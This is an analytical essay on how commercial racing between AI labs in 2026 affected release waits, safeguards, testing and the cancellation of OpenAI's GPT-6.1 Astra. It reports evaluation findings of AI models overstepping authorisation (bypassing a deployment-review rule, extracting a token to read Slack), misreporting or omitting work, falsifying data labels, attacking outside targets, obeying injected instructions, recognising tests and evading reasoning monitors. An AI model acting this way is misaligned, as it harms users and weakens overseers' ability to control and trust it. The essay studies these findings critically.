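Both interventions were improvised. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly didn't finish the framework until early August and then kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) still could not tell which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued in June that the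 order really created mandatory advance approval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The interventions also reduced what remained of Anthropic's lead. Fable 5 launched 30 days before GPT-5.6, but customers could use it on only about 11 of those days. An official source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability. If that was accurate, OpenAI caught up about a month earlier than the calculation from Epoch's trend suggests. However, thezvi guessed in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that the model would be good but not quite as good as Mythos.

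### Whether a shared wait removes the pressure

If the government makes both labs wait, neither loses customers to the other by testing during that time. A 30-day wait contains about 21 business days, so a lab could complete the 20 business days of testing that the European Code of Practice suggests without delaying its launch. Finishing the tests in a week wouldn't let it launch any earlier.

This only works for tests that labs do during the wait. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have to hand over a model 30 days before launch. Whichever hands over first still launches first, with the same lead as before. Both therefore have as much reason as ever to rush training and any checks before the handover. They may also hand over a less finished checkpoint, which would make the government's tests a poorer guide to the released model.

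The waits in summer 2026 didn't have even this limited effect, because they were unequal and unpredictable. Anthropic lost a product that customers had already begun to use, while OpenAI had to postpone a launch. Neither company could have planned extra tests, because neither knew how long its wait would last. The government did at least restrict both companies. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and thought the news about GPT-5.6 showed it wasn't.

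Companies also kept competing with models less capable than those that worried the government. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on hold, and presented it as a cheaper and faster version of Opus 4.8. A company can win many coding customers with a model like that.

Labs also continued training models. The commentator Andrew Curran, whom thezvi quotes, argued that the policy slows only the release of models, so the gap between what labs have and what the public can use will keep growing. The common rule in Gan's model would limit how fast labs do research, which the June policy did not do. Longer waits before release could increase the remaining danger if labs use increasingly strong models internally in the meantime.

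The arrangement does not cover foreign labs. RANE warned that limits on American models could let Chinese competitors take the market, and in June Curran estimated that those competitors were about nine months behind. By October, Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. A shared one-month delay would use up little of a nine-month lead, but the argument for speed gets stronger as the lead shrinks.

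A fixed wait for everyone would probably protect the last stage of testing, which outside evaluators most often have to rush. It would do little to reduce the competition to reach that stage quickly. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. That could add useful scrutiny, but the promise doesn't give private evaluators such as METR or Apollo more time.

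### Fewer refusals

Customers complained about Fable's safeguards from the start, and Anthropic loosened them twice. On 7 August it announced a new biology classifier that reduced interventions by about 85 per cent. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 with new hacking safeguards, and said that Claude Code users would see about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. (News reports in September often presented both cuts as new.)

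The commercial motive is well documented. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Axios described the release as a response to customers' concerns. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists price, data retention and safeguards together as customer complaints. Anthropic also cut the price of cached text by 75 per cent, which lowers a typical bill by about a quarter. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasts Anthropic's release with OpenAI's announcement the same day that it would limit the hacking abilities of its coming Astra model.

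Interventions can fall because of better targeting or weaker protection, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, of which 950 are harmless and 50 dangerous. A better classifier might block 150, including all 50 dangerous ones. A less sensitive version of the original might also block 150, of which only seven or eight were dangerous. Interventions fall by 85 per cent in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing how many dangerous requests now get through.

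Most of the change for biology looks like better targeting. Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train the classifier on what to block, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained it. The new version allows questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. It still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the change a careful bet.

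The published evidence is thin, however. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its August announcement doesn't include a miss rate from before or after the adjustment. In August, Anthropic described the 85 per cent as the fall in all biology-related interventions in its tests, but in September it described it as the fall for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The two figures would be about the same if nearly all the blocked requests were harmless, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

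Anthropic says that hacking interventions fell by 60 per cent "in part" because Fable 5.1 may now search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. It doesn't say how much of the fall comes from this looser rule and how much from a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 was also at least as good at hacking as Fable 5.

There is a reasonable argument for the new rule. Epoch's review suggests that older and even small open models could already find many flaws, and that the Mythos models stand out mainly in exploiting them. Fable 5.1 still refuses to write exploits, attack systems on request or look for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code isn't available. On this view, Anthropic's restrictions now begin where the unusual danger does. But an attacker needs to both find and exploit flaws, and could use Fable to find one and another model to exploit it. Mythos Preview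 also raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, so its help with finding flaws was still useful to an attacker.

The change is hard to reconcile with the government's position in June. The government had removed Fable from the market after researchers tricked the model into identifying flaws, and less than three months later Anthropic let every user of a stronger model ask it directly to identify them. Either the June order was an overreaction or the September rule was too loose. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions working with the government on access for biologists but does not say what the government thought of the new rule on flaws.

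Anthropic published more about hacking than about biology. The Fable 5.1 system card reports separate tests of which requests the safeguards catch and how well they resist attack. Two outside organisations tested the safeguards, and the security firm Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic also kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for the less capable Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless requests.

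None of the tests revealed a "critical severity" jailbreak. In June, Anthropic had reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which is a different standard. Under the scale Anthropic proposed after the Amazon report, severity also depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how much effort it takes and how easily others could discover it. A universal jailbreak that needed weeks of expert work might therefore not count as critical.

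TechSpot reports that Anthropic also paused external hacking evaluations that summer, after earlier Claude models took unauthorised actions against real systems during unusually permissive tests. Anthropic resumed the evaluations with better containment and monitoring. The pause was meant to make the tests safer rather than to save time, but it came in the months before a launch.

Anthropic loosened its safeguards most clearly on data retention. In June it had insisted on keeping business customers' Fable traffic for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests. In September it announced a replacement that stores the data on computers the customer controls and lets Anthropic's automated systems check it there for misuse. The replacement was due in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention, so Anthropic gave up one safeguard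 for them before the next was ready. Anthropic knows these businesses, which reduces the risk, but a thief with a stolen company account would also benefit from the lack of retention.

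## September 2026: two launches in one day and one cancelled

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser hacking safeguards. The same day, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would have tighter ones. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By the end of the month, OpenAI had released Astra in stages and launched two cheaper models within hours of a new one from Anthropic. It had also cancelled Astra's successor, the clearest case so far of poor test results stopping a release.

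### Astra in stages

Over the summer, both companies' models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and both companies had briefly paused some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It gives no earlier launch date, so OpenAI's statement is the only evidence that the date moved. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first decided that the model might be "Critical". Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that this was a little under two months after GPT-5.6, so the release came quickly even if it was delayed.

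The first users were a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI held back the most advanced hacking abilities for longer, giving them first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. Most programmers therefore waited only a short time, and the staged release probably cost OpenAI little coding revenue.

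Customers did have to accept some clumsy safeguards. OpenAI warned that its checks might stop legitimate work, including long agent jobs with no obvious connection to hacking. When the monitor pauses a task in Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. Anthropic had made a similar tradeoff with Fable in June.

Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, but had fast access with visible reasoning on only two of them. In one test, the model labelled data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. At its highest reasoning setting, though, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Because of this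 awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. As with Opus 4.6 in January, Apollo probably had too little time to design tests that the model wouldn't recognise as tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute built a new test that gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra acted maliciously towards targets outside the exercise. For example, it invented identities to win the trust of a software project's developers and get harmful code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra acted maliciously towards outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also often suspected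 that the environment was simulated, which may have made it less careful. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely to carry out such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's tests suggested the opposite. When it planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target, Sol attacked it in 55 per cent of runs and Astra never did. The tests differ in many ways, so both results could be right. But when OpenAI released Astra, it had an outside warning that the model could exceed its authorisation, one of the faults that later stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

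OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal bad behaviour, and warned that if the decline continued, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It released the model anyway because Astra broke restrictions less often in most of its tests. The Stack reported that Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, called for companies to agree on shared limits "in order to avoid races to the bottom". A lab that held back a model until its reasoning was easier to monitor would lose time to any rival that didn't. Carroll's remark shows that someone close to the testing took this danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that such a race affected Astra's release.

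OpenAI also delayed its announcement post and then changed some of the benchmark scores in it, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson said that scores vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint and set-up, and that the company had corrected them to give its best estimates. The changed scores were mostly for comparing products, so the changes are better evidence about the competition for customers than about the safety tests.

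### 22 September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI followed within hours with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper, faster versions of Astra. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* points out that both chief executives had called for slower AI development just days before. The launches show that neither company was ready to slow its releases alone, though an executive can consistently want a limit on all companies and keep competing until there is one.

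There is no public evidence that either company moved its date. OpenAI published test results for Sol and Luna on the same day, so it can't have prepared the launch that morning in response to Opus. As with the two launches in February, at most it may have chosen the day or hour with its rival in mind.

The commercial pressure is easier to see. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 nearly matched Fable's performance at a significantly lower price, and OpenAI said that its new models substantially outperformed Anthropic's best. The Straits Times mentions competition from cheap models, particularly Chinese ones, and the need to earn a return on huge investments. Anthropic was also near the end of a quarter in which its growth had slowed. Low prices matter a great deal to companies that run thousands of coding jobs, though these models were also for other work.

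OpenAI tested Sol and Luna less extensively than Astra and described the results in an appendix to Astra's system card. OpenAI doesn't say how long the tests took, and the alignment and preparedness parts of the appendix contain only OpenAI's own results. It rated both models "High" for hacking and biology, as it had their GPT-5.6 predecessors, and reused the same safeguards. It skipped the tests for "Critical" biological ability on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for "High".

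These shortcuts seem reasonable when testing for dangerous abilities. On a set of recently disclosed browser flaws, Sol wrote working attacks at most 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for Astra. The European Code's exemption for models no riskier than earlier ones would probably cover both.

A less capable model can still behave worse. In one test, an agent doing a browsing task came across a message board with instructions to leak private information or approve illicit access. Astra never followed them, but GPT-6 Sol did in 11 per cent of the runs where it found the board, down from 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-6 Sol received 36 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more of its minor flags were for sending data where it shouldn't go. An outside evaluator might have helped most with problems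 of this kind, because they depend more on how a model tends to behave than on what it can do.

Opus 5.5 was cheaper than Fable but had the same safeguards for hacking, biology and AI model design. In Anthropic's own tests, it was also the company's best-aligned model to date. But Opus 5.5 often suspected that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

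Testers can partly correct for such suspicion. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, then removed every case in which either model had mentioned a possible test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this filter misses cases where a model suspects a test without writing it down, and Astra reveals less in its reasoning than older models did.

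### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, six days after the two launches, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or did not accurately report what it had and hadn't done. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra.

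Jain told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that GPT-6.1 Astra also showed less "laziness" than earlier models, meaning that it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent finds that it has no access to the database it needs. A lazy agent stops. An agent that is too persistent finds an administrator's password in another file and uses it. A good agent does whatever it can without the database, then explains what is missing and asks. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can easily make it too persistent.

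Both faults would cost a coding customer money, and OpenAI's simulated tasks for GPT-6 Astra include some realistic examples. In one, a user asked Astra to make an emergency change and deploy it from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main, reviewed version, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In another, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

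Serious cases like these were rare, with 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. But a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about six. OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from what customers do, so the rate for customers could be higher or lower. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than this model at staying within its authority, though Jain's statement includes no figures.

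Inaccurate reports make such mistakes harder to fix. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight reads its summary in the morning, not every command it ran. If the summary doesn't mention that the agent added an exception to a deployment rule, the exception may stay there until an attacker exploits it or it lets a bad release through. If the agent wrongly says that it ran the tests, the customer may ship broken code.

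So safety and commercial interest may well have aligned, at least in the long run. They could have conflicted in the short run, because customers notice immediately when an agent gives up but may not notice for months that it exceeded its authority. More persistent models also tend to finish more benchmark tasks. OpenAI could probably have sold GPT-6.1 Astra as a better coding agent in October and dealt with the complaints later.

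### What changed in seven weeks

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers got a new top model 17 to 47 days later than planned.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a retrained GPT-6.1 or a different model, or what it did about the two faults. After another security incident on 20 September, which involved a different model, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions, according to Mint. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI said on 28 September it would resume training only after improving its safeguards, including live monitoring and stronger containment during tests. OpenAI may therefore have spent some of the seven weeks securing its own systems.

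OpenAI's advice to developers is the best clue to a change in the model's behaviour. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the new model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when it isn't sure what the user wants. Developers who find this too cautious can tell it to keep working on reasonable assumptions that are easy to reverse, and to check before doing anything destructive. This suggests that OpenAI made the model more cautious and let customers decide how much of that caution to keep, though a prompting guide is weak evidence about safety.

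The GPT-6.2 system card addresses the two faults more directly. According to its summary, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those with agents, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". By the standard of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI seems to have fixed the authorisation problem but only part of the reporting problem.

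An agent that finishes a feature without mentioning that one test wouldn't run hasn't necessarily said anything false, so this fault is milder than lying about an action. But the customer may still ship code that doesn't work, and the omission is related to the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled version, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the cancelled version.

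Other results had also worsened. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and before release it adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. Zvi thinks similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. This is a fair worry, though nobody can measure how much of a good score comes from recognising the test.

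Outside testing of dangerous abilities was fairly broad. The UK institute and Irregular tested hacking, and Sequitur Research and SecureBio tested biology. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the model detected some of the tests and underperformed. Sequitur's tests may also have measured different skills from OpenAI's.

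OpenAI also tightened its protections around GPT-6.2 Astra by expanding its monitoring for misbehaviour and planning to give the version with fewer hacking refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. It had an additional reason to do so because Astra was the first model it released that reached "High" for AI self-improvement. A model that misreports its work is especially dangerous in that area because researchers could base later models and safety tests on its false results.

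### A real barrier or a version OpenAI could spare

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, where a new coding model would have been useful. OpenAI's head of safety systems named the tests the model failed, and the faults were specific. The decision looks stricter than the company's earlier practice, since it released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with small declines it knew about. This suggests that testing can stop a launch at OpenAI even when a rival has just released a strong model.

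But OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, because customers had other new products to try while they waited. GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days and was at the top of most leaderboards, according to Engadget. On the day of the conference, OpenAI launched dots, a set of always-on agents built on that model. By November it had also released a GPT-6.1 version of Sol, whose prices appear in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

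OpenAI also didn't treat every lapse of authorisation as a reason to stop a launch. It launched Dots after a deliberately difficult test in which an agent worked through a series of related tasks whose limits kept changing. The agent did something moderately outside its authority in 8.6 per cent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

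Political pressure may also explain the cancellation. OpenAI had apologised that same Monday for one of its security incidents, and its president was due to meet President Trump the next day. Florida's attorney general also wanted a court to stop the company developing new products without outside safety standards. Cancelling a model for safety reasons was good publicity then. That made it easier for OpenAI to act on the model's faults, though it doesn't mean they were a pretext.

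OpenAI's decisions that autumn mostly fit a simple rule of releasing a model only if it behaves about as well as the last one. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI released it despite the UK institute's findings. OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra, apart from the omissions in its reports. OpenAI hasn't stated such a rule, and it would be a weak one if tests become easier for models to recognise. It would still restrict releases, because competition can't lower the previous model's score.

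OpenAI lost ground to its rivals while it waited. Before GPT-6.2 arrived, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a broad index of ability, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, above Gemini's 60 but below Fable's 65. OpenAI also cut Astra's price by 20 per cent and advertised how much less it cost per task than Fable. In September, however, OpenAI couldn't have known exactly when its rivals would catch up, so these later results are weak evidence of how much it expected to lose by waiting.

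Both readings can be true. Most likely, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 because of the test results, and its strong position made those results easy to accept. Keeping to the same standard was harder when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, because by then OpenAI was behind on some measures and the new model still had a known weakness in how it reported its work. If that weakness was much milder than GPT-6.1's, OpenAI kept to its standard, but if it was about as bad, OpenAI had lowered the standard once rivals were ahead. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both models' scores on the same reporting test.

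## Autumn 2026: Anthropic's stock-market listing and its delayed training run

While OpenAI was working on a replacement for its cancelled model, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It published its prospectus on 26 October, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Customers won't see that model for months, and Anthropic already has a new one to sell to programmers.

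| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for a listing |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 goes on sale |
| 20 October | METR reviews part of Anthropic's risk report |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus, which mentions a delay to training |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come out |
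| 19 November | Shares start trading, after an offer at $83 each |
| 30 November | Amodei gives the length of the delay and proposes a law |

### A launch ten days before the listing

A company about to sell shares has a reason to show investors a new product, and Anthropic's growth had just slowed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a programmer who uses coding agents every day, points out that Anthropic repeatedly issued warnings about AI around the time of a launch or financing event that year. The writer admits having no proof that the timing was deliberate.

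Chance alone would produce a similar gap between the listing and the nearest model launch. Anthropic released at least nine models between 5 February and 9 November, or about one every five weeks. If the launches had been evenly spaced, a randomly chosen listing date would have fallen an average of about nine days from the nearest launch. The actual gap was ten days. There is also no public record of a previously planned release date for Fable 5.2, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic moved the launch.

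The listing may even have made Anthropic more careful. The share sale raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a serious incident with the new model had lowered the share price by 5 per cent, the sale would have raised about $4 billion less, roughly five times the high estimate given earlier for the cost of a month's delay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that an incident at any lab could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

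The new shareholders can't order Anthropic to release a model. Anthropic gave a company owned by its founders a special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. But investors can sell their shares, and if that lowers the price, the founders and any staff who own shares lose money too.

There is little evidence on whether Anthropic hurried the testing of Fable 5.2. It released the model 69 days after Fable 5.1, compared with 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but a slightly shorter gap is weak evidence of rushed tests. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, a doubt that running the same tests for longer would not remove.

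METR had raised a broader concern 20 days before the launch. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

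The review covers the situation in July, so it doesn't assess Fable 5.2. But if the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, each more capable model weakens the argument that the risk is low, unless the safeguards also improve.

Anthropic similarly admitted to investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (prospectus, quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* also reports a warning that Anthropic has to decide when a model has had enough testing to launch and can't guarantee that it will restrict the right abilities. Like the prospectus's other risk factors, these warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic was hurrying. METR's review is better evidence because METR was not selling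 shares.

### What Anthropic postponed

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The lab then trains it further to follow instructions, write code and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), so a model that starts pretraining in January probably will not go on sale before spring.

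Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of the training run "from November to January", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

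Amodei described two other delays in the same essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its classifiers for catching misuse weren't good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both statements but presents the six-week pretraining delay as a delay to a model's release. The paused releases are more relevant to launch dates than the pretraining delay, but Amodei doesn't name the models or give dates in that passage.

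Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the extra time partly to move more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved. The company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving the data and practice tasks it uses in training.

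An earlier transfer affected products more directly. After Claude models took unauthorised actions in tests that summer, Anthropic paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the engineers could return only after meeting set security criteria, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Anthropic would not have done this if it put coding revenue above everything else, though customers also want a secure, reliable service.

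### What six weeks cost

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size over Chinese labs. Models that anyone can download are closer behind, trailing closed models by about four months according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

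METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

Two other things make the delay less of a setback for Anthropic than it sounds. Anthropic can use its rented computers in the meantime to serve customers or to improve models it has already pretrained. OpenAI had also just lost time, taking 50 days to launch a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, so Anthropic could wait six weeks without necessarily falling behind its main rival. This made waiting easier, but it doesn't mean Anthropic delayed because OpenAI had.

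### The prospectus and the essay

Anthropic first disclosed a training delay in the prospectus, telling investors that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. In the essay five weeks later, Amodei presented a delay as evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously.

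Tech Trenches assumes that both documents describe the same delay, which is likely but not certain. A move from November to January is longer than a month, and both accounts mention stolen weights, but only the essay gives alignment as a reason. If it is the same delay, Anthropic told investors about it before the original start date. Starting in November after all would then have been legally risky.

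The two accounts are compatible, because a delay can cost a company money and still be right. But the prospectus shows that part of the reason for the delay was commercial. A rival who stole the weights could run Anthropic's best model without paying to train it, so even a company that cared only about profit would want to protect them. The commercial case for alignment work is weaker, because much of the harm from a badly aligned model would fall on people who aren't customers.

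Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic did disclose incidents in its prospectus, in which four models had reached real computer systems from inside hacking tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Amodei was contrasting the delay before the next model with the summer pause, which was a response to unauthorised actions by Claude models.

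The documents differ most on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models speed up the development of their successors, and the company believes it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the essay, Amodei asks for laws to limit how fast the process can go. A company can want both if the limit applies to everyone, but Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to drop any limit that applied to it alone. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

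### A wait before the next generation

Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, staff can still use the model for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on 1 March. Until 15 March, its researchers can use the new model to look for security flaws or test other models for deception, but they have to use the previous model for help designing a better training method. The proposed law would extend that restriction until the end of April or May.

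Anthropic hopes to use the gap to find problems in the new model before it can pass them on. A model that writes training code could introduce a flaw into its successor, and the company warns in its prospectus that such flaws would be hard to detect. The European Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for testing. Fourteen calendar days include only ten business days, while 60 include more than 40. But the wait helps only if evaluators have access to the model from the start and use the time to test it.

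The wait also has no direct effect on sales. It restricts internal research, so a lab that had finished its pre-release tests could sell the new model to programmers before its own researchers were allowed to use it in their work. A lab competing for coding revenue would have as much reason as before to finish those tests quickly. The proposal slows the development of each new generation of models without changing the weekly competition for customers.

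*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that waiting periods would only modestly slow even the longer race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay exceeds a single wait, presumably because each new generation has to wait in turn. It stays small because research continues with the last model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay superintelligence by that much.

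The result depends on a model of events that haven't happened, and it measures only delay. If testers found a serious flaw during the wait and the lab fixed it, the benefit could be much larger than that of a four-month delay alone.

Another weakness of the self-imposed version is that Anthropic decides whether each project counts as alignment or capability research. The two overlap, since a method that makes a coding agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei mentions evaluators who judge this distinction but doesn't mention a published log of which jobs used the new model.

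### What outsiders can check

Critics' main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. Outsiders won't see the new one either, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start the run. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the pause might be an ordinary gap between training runs, when the company would have been refining its latest models anyway.

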